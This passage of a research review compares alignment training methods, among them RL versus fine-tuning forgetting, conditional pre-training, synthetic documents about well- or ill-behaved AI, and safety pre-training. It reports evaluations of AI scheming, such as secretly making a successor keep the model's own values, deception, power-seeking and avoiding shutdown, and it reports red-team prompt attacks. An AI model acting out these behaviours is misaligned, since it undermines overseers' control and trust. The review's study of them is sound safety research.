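| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

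Some of the losses from fine-tuning are too large for lost knowledge alone to explain. After fine-tuning on Countdown, the Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 41.6% to zero, whereas after GRPO it was 42.0%. The fine-tuned model had probably started answering ordinary requests in the wrong form.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning by training dozens of copies of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry or tool use. To allow for the possibility that one method had better settings, they tried many learning rates and batch sizes and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between the new skill and performance on six unrelated benchmarks. As the new skill improved, benchmark performance hardly changed with GRPO but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most steeply when the models were trained on mathematics. Fine-tuning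 on chemistry gave the same trade-off at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

#### Which part of reinforcement learning matters

The KL penalty does not seem to be the main reason reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues used no penalty, and Chen and colleagues found similar forgetting when they ran GRPO with and without it, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. Chen and colleagues also tried REINFORCE, an older algorithm that does not compare answers within a group. It learned less than GRPO in most cases but still forgot far less than supervised fine-tuning.

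Learning from wrong answers does not explain the difference either. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on chemistry, varying whether they used on-policy data and whether they used negative examples. The two on-policy methods behaved alike and preserved more of the model's earlier abilities, even though one trained only on correct answers.

However, the answers have to come from a recent version of the model. The model still forgot a great deal when Chen and colleagues fine-tuned it on correct answers sampled once from the starting model. When they instead sampled new answers at the start of each pass through the data, Qwen models matched ordinary fine-tuning on the new task with little or no forgetting. This takes less compute than generating answers at every step, as reinforcement learning does. Fine-tuning on answers saved from a GRPO run also worked nearly as well as GRPO itself.

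#### Why the model's own answers keep it close

Chen and colleagues explain the effect through the two directions of the KL divergence. If $\pi^*$ is the ideal model for the new task, supervised fine-tuning minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the two differ in where the samples come from, which is the target $\pi^*$ in the first case and the model being trained, $\pi_\theta$, in the second.

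Fine-tuning must therefore give probability to every demonstration, wherever it lies, and may take that probability from old behaviour. Reinforcement learning can shift one part of the distribution and leave the rest unchanged. In a simulation with bell curves for the old and new behaviour, this worked only if the model started with a separate curve for each. With separate curves, fine-tuning lost 0.12 of the overlap with the old behaviour and reinforcement learning lost almost none. With a single curve, reinforcement learning lost slightly more than fine-tuning, 0.70 against 0.64. Reinforcement learning also caused forgetting when the new target was far from the model's existing behaviour.

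Shenfeld and colleagues put the same idea in terms of distance. Suppose a model answers wrongly half the time and gives three correct answers with probabilities of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. Keeping only its correct samples raises these probabilities to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The resulting distribution has a KL divergence of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ from the original, the least possible for a model that is always right. If the demonstrations always contain the rarest correct answer, fine-tuning pulls the model towards a distribution with a divergence of $\log 20 \approx 3.0$. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the closest of all fully correct models, but only under idealised conditions that neural networks do not generally meet.

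### How well does KL divergence predict forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the distance a model moves on the new task determines how much it forgets, whatever the training method. They measure it as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x))\big],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. A developer can compute this without any old data.

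To test it with little compute, they trained a small network to recognise items of clothing and to label handwritten digits as any digit of the right parity, then trained it further on the digits alone. A curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, compared with 71% for the language models. They also calculated which correct digit labels were closest to the network's existing answers. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which is good evidence that the choice of target matters more than the algorithm.

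In the small network, parameter change predicted forgetting poorly. Total absolute change explained 34% of the variation in forgetting. Change weighted by Fisher information, which elastic weight consolidation penalises, explained 58%. This is a reason to prefer penalties on answers to penalties on parameter change, although a measure that predicts forgetting poorly across different methods could still be a useful penalty within a single method.

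Chen and colleagues found a weaker correlation between divergence and forgetting in their two smallest models, 0.52 across methods and tasks. GRPO produced the least divergence and the least forgetting, but the two kinds of fine-tuning did not fit this pattern. On MMLU, the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters diverged three times as much when it learned from the larger model's answers as from its own, yet it forgot slightly less. Some of this may be noise, since they estimated the divergence from 100 examples and pooled tasks on which its size differed greatly.

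The theory does not easily explain the result for fine-tuning on the starting model's own correct answers. Those answers come from the correct distribution closest to the starting model, so training on them should have changed the model very little. But after such training on MMLU, the smallest Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 after GRPO, and its divergence was nearly ten times as large. It probably fitted the few sampled answers too closely, and so changed more than it needed to in order to match the distribution they came from.

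InstructGPT is an older counterexample to the claim that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. Its PPO stage was on-policy and had a KL penalty, yet it lowered the largest model's SQuADv2 score by 13.9 points, after supervised fine-tuning had lowered it by only 3.9. Lin and colleagues also found steady losses when they trained a model on its own best answers. Both used a learned reward model to score answers. A checkable reward stops rising once the answer is right, but a learned reward can keep rising as the style changes, so training may keep changing the model. The two 2025 studies trained skills with checkable answers, so their results may not fully apply to alignment with human preferences.

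On-policy data is not always the best way to teach preferences either. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* that on-policy data was three times as effective as a fixed dataset for DPO with Llama-3, but only 0.4 times as effective with Zephyr. They propose that a model first needs varied examples to acquire preferences, and benefits from high-quality examples only later. They measured the success of alignment but not forgetting, so a developer might accept a less effective on-policy dataset if it caused less forgetting.

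### Choosing which preferences to train on

A developer with a fixed preference dataset can also leave out the pairs likely to do the most damage. In August 2026, Kim and colleagues proposed BALIGN, a selection rule for DPO that gives each pair three risk scores.

The first score uses the starting model's existing preference. Let $\bar{\ell}(y)$ be the average log-probability per token that the starting model gives to an answer $y$. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the margin is

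$$\Delta p = \bar{\ell}(y_w) - \bar{\ell}(y_l).$$

A margin far from zero in either direction counts as risky, for the reasons given earlier.

The length score rises with the difference in length between the two answers. DPO adds up changes in log-probability over all tokens, so if the preferred answer is 200 tokens longer, raising the log-probability of every token in both answers by 0.01 increases the margin by 2, even though the model has learned nothing about quality. The similarity score measures how much vocabulary the pair shares with a sample of general tasks, giving rare words more weight. When Kim and colleagues split the data by each score in turn, the riskiest fifth by length caused 2.19 points of forgetting, compared with 0.38 for the safest. Similarity hardly affected forgetting, but the model learned less than half as much about preferences from the most similar fifth as from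 the least similar.

BALIGN scales the scores to a common range, adds them with an adjustable weight on similarity, and keeps the 5% of pairs with the lowest total. The table shows the general capability lost and the preference accuracy gained, in points:

| Model and data | All pairs: lost / gained | Random 5%: lost / gained | BALIGN 5%: lost / gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, helpfulness | 5.35 / 3.76 | 2.09 / 3.16 | 0.86 / 4.61 |
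| Llama-3.1-8B, harmlessness | 5.42 / 8.67 | 1.08 / 7.00 | 0.93 / 10.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, helpfulness | 2.31 / 3.33 | 1.13 / 1.92 | 0.38 / 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmlessness | 1.49 / 8.06 | 0.70 / 3.46 | 0.13 / 8.37 |

BALIGN lost the least capability of the twelve selection methods compared, and it improved preference accuracy slightly more than training on all the data did. Its advantage held across different strengths of DPO's built-in KL penalty. Scoring the data takes little compute, because it needs at most one pass of the starting model over the data.

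However, much of the reduction in forgetting comes from using less data. Training on a random 5% of the helpfulness set removed between half and four fifths of the loss. All runs made three passes over their data, so the full set took about 1,000 training steps and the 5% subsets about 50. Careful selection contributed more to the preference gains, especially for Qwen.

Both models were already post-trained, so the results concern a further round of alignment. Kim and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each model, using held-out data from the benchmarks that they used to measure capability. A developer who wants to protect other abilities would need suitable examples of those abilities. Preference accuracy is based on which of two given answers the model assigns a higher probability, so it can improve without the model writing better answers of its own.

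## Does alignment data work better during pre-training or after it?

In experiments so far, models that received alignment data throughout pre-training have behaved better than models that received it only later or not at all. But the models that started early also saw more of the data, so these experiments do not show that starting early caused the improvement. Developers who can add good data throughout pre-training have some reason to do so, but there is much less evidence on whether the same data would work as well if added later.

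### Labelling text during pre-training

The case for starting alignment in pre-training goes back largely to Korbak, Shi and colleagues' *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). They trained small models, with 124 million parameters each, to avoid one of three faults: toxic language, personal information such as email addresses and phone numbers, or Python code that breaks the PEP8 style guide. Each model was trained on 3.32 billion tokens, about 27 per parameter.

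Despite the paper's title, software rather than people judged the training text. A classifier estimated how likely each sentence was to be toxic, a detector counted the items of personal information in each sentence, and a style checker counted the errors in each line of code. The reward $R$ for a sentence or line was the negative of the resulting score, so cleaner text had a higher reward.

Ordinary pre-training raises the log-probability $\log \pi_\theta(x)$ of every document $x$. The simplest way to use the rewards is filtering, which ignores documents with a low average. For a document made up of segments $x^1, \dots, x^n$, the objective to maximise is

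$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{filter}}(x) = \begin{cases} \log \pi_\theta(x) & \text{if } \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(x^i) > t, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $t$ is a threshold. To keep the number of training tokens the same, Korbak and colleagues trained several times on the documents that remained.

Conditional training labels the text instead, with a marker $c^i$ in front of each segment:

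$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cond}}(x) = \log \pi_\theta(c^1, x^1, \dots, c^n, x^n), \qquad c^i = \begin{cases} \text{good} & \text{if } R(x^i) \ge t, \\ \text{bad} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

When the model is in use, the developer supplies the marker for good and blocks the marker for bad. The other objectives tested include unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of the tokens in bad segments, and two regression methods, which give more weight to segments with higher rewards.

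#### How the markers work

Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, interprets conditional training as an application of Bayes' rule. The model learns to approximate

$$p(x \mid \text{good}) \propto p(x)\, p(\text{good} \mid x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the distribution of ordinary web text and $p(\text{good} \mid x)$ is the probability that the scorer marks $x$ as good.

Suppose that 2% of the sentences that could follow a certain passage are insults, and that the scorer marks 1% of insults and 95% of other sentences as good. After the marker for good, the probability of an insult is

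$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.01}{0.02 \times 0.01 + 0.98 \times 0.95} \approx 0.0002,$$

or about one in 5,000 instead of one in 50. After the marker for bad, the same calculation gives 29%. The model therefore still knows how to write insults, and anyone who could insert the marker for bad would get many more of them. But the model also learns whatever else the bad sentences contain, such as facts and vocabulary, which filtering would throw away.

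#### Results with labelled text

Korbak and colleagues had each model write 4,096 short texts without a prompt. The average probability of toxicity was 0.0141 after standard training and 0.0011 after conditional training. As a rough measure of general ability, they also calculated how far each model's predictions were from GPT-3's. On all three tasks, no other method beat conditional training on both measures.

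Filtering was the best or second-best method for removing the fault, but in the experiments on personal information and code it moved the model furthest from GPT-3. The two regression methods reduced the faults only slightly, and unlikelihood training worked well only for toxicity.

Models given conditional training did about as well as models given standard training on most tests of general ability. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, models averaged 72.1 after standard training, 71.4 after conditional training in the toxicity experiment, and 72.5 after conditional training in the experiment on personal information. The gap was larger for code, where conditionally trained models solved fewer programming problems than models given standard training.

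The team also used InstructGPT to write prompts meant to provoke each fault, over ten rounds that built on the most successful prompts so far. On toxicity and personal information, scores after conditional training were up to ten times lower than after standard training. But they were still rising in the tenth round, so a more persistent attacker could probably have raised them further.

These results share a weakness because the same scorer labelled the training text and evaluated the finished model. A model could have learned to avoid what the toxicity classifier detects while still writing offensive text that the classifier misses.

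### Earlier feedback or more feedback?

Korbak and colleagues then tested whether feedback works better in pre-training than afterwards. They took models that had gone through 50% or 90% of standard pre-training and used conditional training for the rest. All runs ended after about the same total number of tokens. These are the results for personal information, where the score is the average number of items per character:

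| When conditional training was used | Tokens with feedback | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 3.32 billion | 0.0013 |
| Last half | 1.66 billion | 0.0018 |
| Last tenth | about 0.3 billion | 0.0023 |

The paper and Korbak's thesis both give 3.3 billion tokens for the last run, but that is the size of the whole training set. The set-up implies about 0.3 billion. The model trained with feedback throughout produced about 1.3 items of personal information per thousand characters, compared with 2.3 for the model given feedback only in the last tenth of training. Starting feedback late also gave worse results for toxicity and code style.

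The models trained with feedback throughout were also harder to attack. In the experiment on personal information, it took ten rounds of hostile prompts to bring them to the score that a model given feedback only late in training reached after one round.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that teaching a model good behaviour from the start is better than letting it learn bad behaviour and then trying to undo it. They cite earlier findings that large models are slow to forget their training data. But the model trained with feedback throughout also saw twice as many labelled tokens as the model given feedback only in the last half of training, and about ten times as many as the model given it only in the last tenth. None of their runs varied the timing while holding the number of labelled tokens fixed.

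There is good reason to think the quantity of feedback matters. During conditional pre-training, the scores kept falling as the models saw more labelled text, with no clear sign of levelling off, so more feedback helped even when the starting point was the same. Korbak and colleagues also write that alignment is closely tied to how much feedback a model receives.

The late runs were also at a disadvantage because their models had never seen the markers and had to learn what they meant. Behaviour and general ability both dropped noticeably for about the first 100 million tokens after the markers appeared, a third of the shortest run. The team gave the new markers sensible starting values to soften the drop, but this did not eliminate it.

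A fairer test would label the same number of tokens in every run and vary only when they appear. The labeled tokens might come in the first half of training for one model, in the last half for another, and evenly throughout for a third. All models would also need some early exposure to the markers, so that none had to learn them from scratch near the end.

The experiment also compares early feedback with an unusual kind of late alignment, supervised fine-tuning without reinforcement learning. Korbak and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left it out because it did worse in their tests. Their results therefore cannot show that labelled pre-training would beat a well-tuned RLHF pipeline. The models were also roughly a thousandth the size of GPT-3.

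For a developer, though, the difference in quantity is partly a reason to use pre-training. A classifier can label billions of tokens with a small fraction of the compute needed to train on them, and pre-training is where a model sees that many tokens. Even the run that used feedback only in the last tenth of training gave it a larger share than the 0.1% to 1.6% that Korbak and colleagues cite as usual for instruction tuning. The experiment supports using a large amount of classifier feedback, whether or not it has to come early.

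### Teaching conduct with documents

Labels can discourage faults that a classifier recognises in a sentence, but they are less useful for faults that seldom show up in one sentence, such as deceiving the people who oversee a model. Tice and colleagues instead added synthetic documents about AI systems to the pre-training data of their 6.9-billion-parameter models (roughly 1% of the tokens). They suspected that a model trained on many accounts of AI behaving dangerously learns to predict such behaviour from an AI assistant, and then behaves that way when it is prompted to act as one.

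To measure this, they had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on texts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one acceptable and one harmful. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it preserve the model's own values.

Of the questions, 2,671 are based on articles and podcasts, and the other 1,503 are based on a textbook. For each question in the first set, the team generated about 2,800 documents in which an AI faces a similar situation and acts well, and a similar number in which it acts badly, for a separate model. The textbook questions have no matching documents.

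The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action, in percent. All the models went through the same post-training, and the last two columns show results with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Pre-training data | Base model: articles | Base model: textbook | Post-trained: articles | Post-trained: textbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
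| Web text without discussion of AI | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 | 23.1 |
| Web text plus documents on misbehaving AI | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 |
| Web text plus documents on well-behaved AI | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.1 |

Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut harmful choices from 45% to 9% on the article questions. The rate also fell from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions, whose scenarios the model had not read about, so the improvement extended to new questions and was not simply memorised answers. However, the textbook questions had the same author and format as the article questions and covered similar risks, so these results do not show whether the improvement would extend to very different situations.

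Post-training reduced the difference between this model and the baseline on the article questions from about 36 percentage points to 24. Without the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the baseline chose the harmful action 35% of the time and the model trained on good documents chose it 13% of the time. The effect of the good documents therefore lasted through at least one round of supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

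#### The odd case of the misbehaving AI

Training on thousands of documents about misbehaving AI made the base model slightly worse on the article questions and had almost no effect on the textbook questions. After post-training, however, this model chose the harmful action 21% of the time, compared with 34% for the baseline, so the documents seemed to have improved its behaviour.

Tice and colleagues suggest that training a model on examples of bad behaviour early may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which they cite, found something similar for toxic language. But the explanation doesn't fit all of Tice and colleagues' results. When bad documents were added only near the end of base-model training, the rate after post-training was 42% to 43%, worse than the baseline.

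The improvement also began before post-training. Over roughly the first 8 billion tokens of midtraining, the model's rate of harmful choices fell substantially, even though the share of bad documents had not changed. Tice and colleagues found no obvious error in their set-up that would explain the fall. They trained only one model on each mixture, so they could not measure how much the results would vary by chance.

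### Problems with the comparison

Tice and colleagues pre-trained models on documents about good conduct, but did not test fine-tuning on the same documents instead. Their main results therefore show that the documents help, but not that they help more during pre-training than after it. The team could have tested this by turning the documents into conversations, as Kutasov and colleagues did at Anthropic, and fine-tuning the baseline model on a similar number of tokens. Adding the documents only at the end of base-model training also worked well, which suggests that an early start may not be essential.

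The safety data used in post-training makes the late approach look even weaker. It came from Olmo 3 and mostly trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and avoid toxic language, whereas the test covers deception, power-seeking and avoiding shutdown. One model had therefore trained on billions of tokens about these topics, while the baseline had hardly any safety training on them.

This mismatch could also explain why post-training raised the best base model's rate of harmful choices from 9% to 13% when the prompt contained no reminder. Tice and colleagues give this explanation, and say that the mismatch complicates direct comparisons between their method and ordinary post-training.

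Other public models give some idea of how weak the baseline was. On the article questions, with the same instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, these were the rates of harmful choices:

| Model | Harmful choices |
|---|---|
| Baseline of Tice and colleagues | 33.5% |
| Llama 2, 7B | 18.8% |
| Olmo 3, 7B | 13.3% |
| Their model with good documents | 9.3% |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 7.7% |

OLMo 2 did better than the model trained on good documents, even though it was not trained on them itself. Both OLMo models were more capable than those of Tice and colleagues, and Olmo 3 was also trained with reinforcement learning, so the table cannot show what caused the lower rates. But it does show that a model of this size can reach a low rate without the documents, so adding them to a stronger pipeline might help much less.

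#### What a choice between two options can measure

The baseline chose the harmful action 45% of the time. A model that did not understand the questions and guessed at random would choose it 50% of the time, so the baseline's rate is weak evidence of a preference for harm. A model that always chose the first option would also score 50%, because the team asked every question with the options in both orders and averaged the results. Of all the models compared, the baseline had the strongest bias towards one position.

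The right answers to the questions are obvious to a capable model. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose the harmful action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. A small model could therefore do well by learning to recognise which answer describes a good AI.

Tice and colleagues acknowledge that the test measures tendencies and not what a model would do in a long task with tools. They did find some evidence that the test is valid, since models they had fine-tuned on harmful advice, such as dangerous medical recommendations, chose the harmful action much more often than before.

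The effect may also depend on how closely the documents match the questions. When the team midtrained models on stories about kind and reliable AI characters instead, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion, harmful choices fell much less than with the documents about high-stakes decisions. The base models hardly differed on tests of the five main personality traits, such as agreeableness, so the documents did not seem to change the model's character in general.

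### Should developers remove the bad text instead?

Removing discussion of AI from the training data helped less than adding good documents. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, removal alone cut the base model's rate of harmful choices from 45% to 31% on the article questions and from 40% to 22% on the textbook questions. Combining removal with adding good documents brought the rate to about 4% on both sets.

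After post-training, removing the discussion made little further difference. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with both changes chose the harmful action 7% of the time on the article questions, compared with 9% for the model that had only the added documents. Without that instruction, the model with both changes did slightly worse, at 16% compared with 13%.

This test removed almost all discussion of AI, good or bad. Its word-list filter flagged 9.3% of the pre-training documents, many of them for neutral technical terms such as "machine learning". The filtered model may therefore have learned little about how an AI system is supposed to behave. A filter that removed only accounts of dangerous AI might have worked better, though it would be harder to build.

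Good documents probably also give a model examples to follow when it could do something harmful, which removing bad documents can't do. Many describe an AI that considers a harmful action and explain why it chose a better one.

#### Why toxic text might help

Li and colleagues make a stronger case for keeping bad text. They argue that a model needs enough examples of toxic language to represent toxicity clearly, and that a clear representation makes toxicity easier to suppress later.

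Their argument starts from the idea that a language model represents features, such as toxicity or the topic of a sentence, as directions in its internal representations. There are more features than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of feature $i$ as its largest overlap with any other feature:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} \lvert v_i \cdot v_j \rvert,$$

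where $v_i$ is a direction of length 1. The value is 0 if the feature is perpendicular to all the others, and 1 if it shares its direction with one of them. Suppose that toxicity overlaps heavily with informal speech. Pushing the model away from toxicity will then also push it away from informal speech, which does unnecessary damage.

They first tested this in a tiny transformer with 12 features and only 4 dimensions. In that case, the largest overlap cannot be below

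$$\sqrt{\frac{12-4}{(12-1)\times 4}} \approx 0.43.$$

Average entanglement was about 0.8 for features with plenty of training data. Features with little data were more entangled, but their entanglement fell towards that level when the team added more examples.

#### Models trained on a toxic forum

Li and colleagues then pre-trained models with the architecture of OLMo-1B. To filtered web text, they added posts from 4chan, an online forum known for offensive language, in proportions from 0% to 25%. They kept the amount of clean text the same and trained two models for each mixture.

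Simple classifiers detected toxic text about one percentage point more accurately, on average, from the internal activations of the model trained on 25% forum posts than from those of the model trained on none. The difference was larger for the model parts that represented toxicity best.

The team tested several ways to make the models less toxic. One was steering, which finds the direction for toxicity in a model's activations and shifts them away from it as the model writes. They also tried ordinary supervised fine-tuning and DPO, with general data that did not specifically target toxicity. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. Lower is better in every column of the table.

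| Pre-training data | Correction | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% toxic | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Clean | Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 28.0 | 2.68 |
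| 10% toxic | Supervised fine-tuning | 37.6 | 25.8 | 2.71 |
| Clean | DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% toxic | DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Pre-training on forum posts made the model more toxic before correction but less toxic after it. With weak steering, the model pre-trained on 10% toxic text was less toxic on both ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, at almost the same loss on web text. The advantage was less consistent with stronger steering. At a loss of about 2.85 to 2.88, this model was much less toxic on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts.

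The DPO results matter more for alignment training than the steering results, because steering changes the model only while it generates text. DPO hardly helped the model pre-trained on clean data, but it reduced the RealToxicityPrompts score of the model pre-trained with toxic data from 46 to 13. After supervised fine-tuning, the model pre-trained with toxic data also scored lower than the clean one, but only by about two points.

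The team also tested an automated attack that searches for prompts that make a model produce harmful content. Without steering, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time against both models. Strong steering reduced this to 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the model trained with 10% toxic text.

Steering worked best with 10% toxic text, and toxicity rose again above that level. Li and colleagues warn that this figure applies to their small models and that developers would need to find their own. The models with forum posts were also trained on more text in total, up to 25.7 billion tokens compared with 20.1 billion for the clean model, which could account for part of the difference.

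#### When to keep bad text

The toxicity experiments give some support to keeping bad text in the pre-training data, provided that the developer also teaches the model how to treat it. Conditional training does this with markers, and Tice and colleagues do it with documents that explain a good choice. Li and colleagues correct the model after pre-training, and without that correction their approach would produce a more toxic model.

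Labels do not always work as well as they did for Korbak and colleagues. Li and colleagues also tried an earlier method that adds a sentence before each passage saying whether the passage is toxic. This method scored 19.0 on ToxiGen, far below the clean model's 41.4, but on RealToxicityPrompts it scored 30.1, almost the same as the clean model's 31.2.

A developer may still have reason to leave some material out. Toxicity is a fault that most people can recognise, and a model needs to know about it to avoid it. But a developer may not want a model to know how to make a dangerous weapon, or exactly how its overseers monitor its reasoning. Tice and colleagues suggest filtering out such material, adding good examples, and putting other accounts of misbehaviour in a better context.

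### Does order matter for knowledge?

Experiments on factual knowledge give cleaner evidence that the order of training can matter. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) tested whether a model that has read a fact can use it to answer a question. They used biographies of 100,000 invented people, much like those that Zheng and colleagues used to study forgetting.

In one experiment, researchers trained models from scratch on a set of biographies, mixed with questions and answers about half of the people. They then tested the models on questions about the other half, for whom the training data had included only biographies. The models answered 86.6% correctly when the biographies came from simple templates, and 77.7% when another language model had written them in a more natural style.

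In another experiment, they trained models on the biographies first and added the questions only in fine-tuning. If each person had only one biography, the models could recite it but often could not answer questions about it, with accuracy as low as 0%. Larger models, longer pre-training and different fine-tuning settings did not solve the problem.

#### Where the model stores a fact

Allen-Zhu and Li attribute this to where the model stores each fact. A biography might give a woman's birthday, then her birth city, then her university. A model can predict the university from all the preceding text without linking it directly to her name. A question about her university contains her name but not the rest of the biography, so a model that hasn't made that link can't answer it.

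Researchers examined the internal representations of models that had seen only one version of each biography. In the models that could answer questions, they could read the facts almost directly from the representation of the person's name. Questions in pre-training seem to encourage the model to store facts this way, because it has to answer them from the name alone.

The models trained on the mixture also learned in an unusual order, first learning facts about people from the questions and answers and only then connecting these facts to the biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to studying to pass a test. They recommend that developers put more question-and-answer data into pre-training instead of saving all of it for fine-tuning.

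In *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, Jiang and colleagues (2024) studied a related change of order, training a model on questions before training it on the documents that contain new facts. As their title indicates, they favour this order. A developer could use it with an existing base model, since only the order of the later training changes.

#### How far the parallel goes

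In the biography experiments, models trained in the conventional order, with the questions last, also became much better at answering questions when Allen-Zhu and Li gave each person several biographies in different words or shuffled the sentences. Adding varied biographies for some people also improved answers about others who had only one.

Besides its timing, the mixture had the advantage that questions made up about 80% of its entries. A real pre-training corpus would contain a far smaller share of questions, and its facts often appear in many forms. The conventional order's failure therefore matters most for facts that appear only once or always in the same words.

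It is unclear whether conduct works the same way. A model may be able to describe honest behaviour without behaving honestly, much as the models here could recite a biography without answering questions about it. If the cause is similar, early examples of good conduct could help the model connect what it reads with what it does, but varied examples might then have much of the same effect later in training. Tice and colleagues used thousands of different documents for each situation, so this variety could explain some of their success.

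## When during pre-training should alignment data enter?

The best time to add alignment data depends on the type of data and how the developer will use the finished model. Documents about well-behaved AI helped almost as much when added only in the last billion tokens of base-model training as when included throughout. Rewritten harmful text and examples of refusal often worked best when introduced partway through pre-training, while tags marking harmful passages usually worked best from the start. Most of these experiments changed the amount of data along with its timing, so they are only a rough guide to when to add it.

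### Rewriting, refusing and tagging

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the information in harmful web pages while changing what a model learns from them. They scored each page for harm from 0 to 5 with two classifiers and used the higher score, because they would rather flag some harmless pages than miss harmful ones.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrote the pages scored 1 to 3 to explain the harm. One original page offered a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, with a short caption and an invitation to post comments. In the new version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains what lynching was and how it came from racism. The team produced more than 100 billion tokens of rewritten text in a dozen formats, including podcasts and classroom lectures.

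They turned the worst pages, those scored 4 or 5, into dialogues in which a user makes a harmful request and an assistant politely refuses and explains why. They then rewrote these dialogues as educational articles, which they call moral education.

Finally, they tagged harmful passages by inserting a special marker at random positions, about one for every 20 tokens. The tags make it possible to generate text with SafeBeam, which keeps several possible continuations at once, whereas ordinary decoding picks each new token at random from the most likely ones. At each step, SafeBeam drops the half most likely to produce the marker next and keeps the most probable of the rest.

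Maini and colleagues tested this on models with 1.7 billion parameters by measuring how often they complied with harmful requests. The base model pre-trained this way complied 11% of the time, compared with 44% for the one given ordinary pre-training. After instruction tuning that included safety examples, every model's rate was close to zero. The difference returned after the models were fine-tuned on harmless school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. The rate rose to 38.8% for the ordinary model and 8.4% for the model trained with the full method.

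They also added the ingredients one at a time and measured the rate after the same fine-tuning:

| Pre-training data | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

Removing harmful pages without adding anything made the model worse. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. In their results, refusals lowered the rate by 8.5 points and moral education by 5.1, although they credit moral education with the largest gain. The tags probably account for most of the remaining drop to about 8%.

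In one of their comparisons, models with tags in pre-training had a rate of about 8% after the mathematics training, compared with about 30% for a model trained on the tags only during instruction tuning. But the second model had gone through standard pre-training, so its training data seems to have lacked the rewritten pages and refusals too. It was also trained on far fewer tags, so the gap can't be attributed to timing alone.

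The new data had little effect on general ability. The average score across nine standard tests was 42.8% with ordinary web text and 42.9% with rewritten pages, refusals and moral education. The score on GSM8K fell from 7.0% to 4.7%, but a model of this size can hardly do these math problems.

### Four starting times

Maini and colleagues used their safety data from the first step of pre-training. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same data but varied when they introduced it. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each. One model received the safety data from the start. Two others trained only on safe web text for the first 20% or 60% of training, then switched to the mixture that included the safety data. A fourth trained only on safe text throughout.

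The table shows which start made the models least likely to go along with harmful requests.

| Model tested | Best start, ordinary decoding | Best start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After benign fine-tuning on GSM8K | about 20% | 0% |

For the bottom row, Sam and colleagues give 20% in their text but "0% or 20%" in a figure caption, so those two models probably performed similarly. The base model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four under ordinary decoding, which agrees with what Maini and colleagues found.

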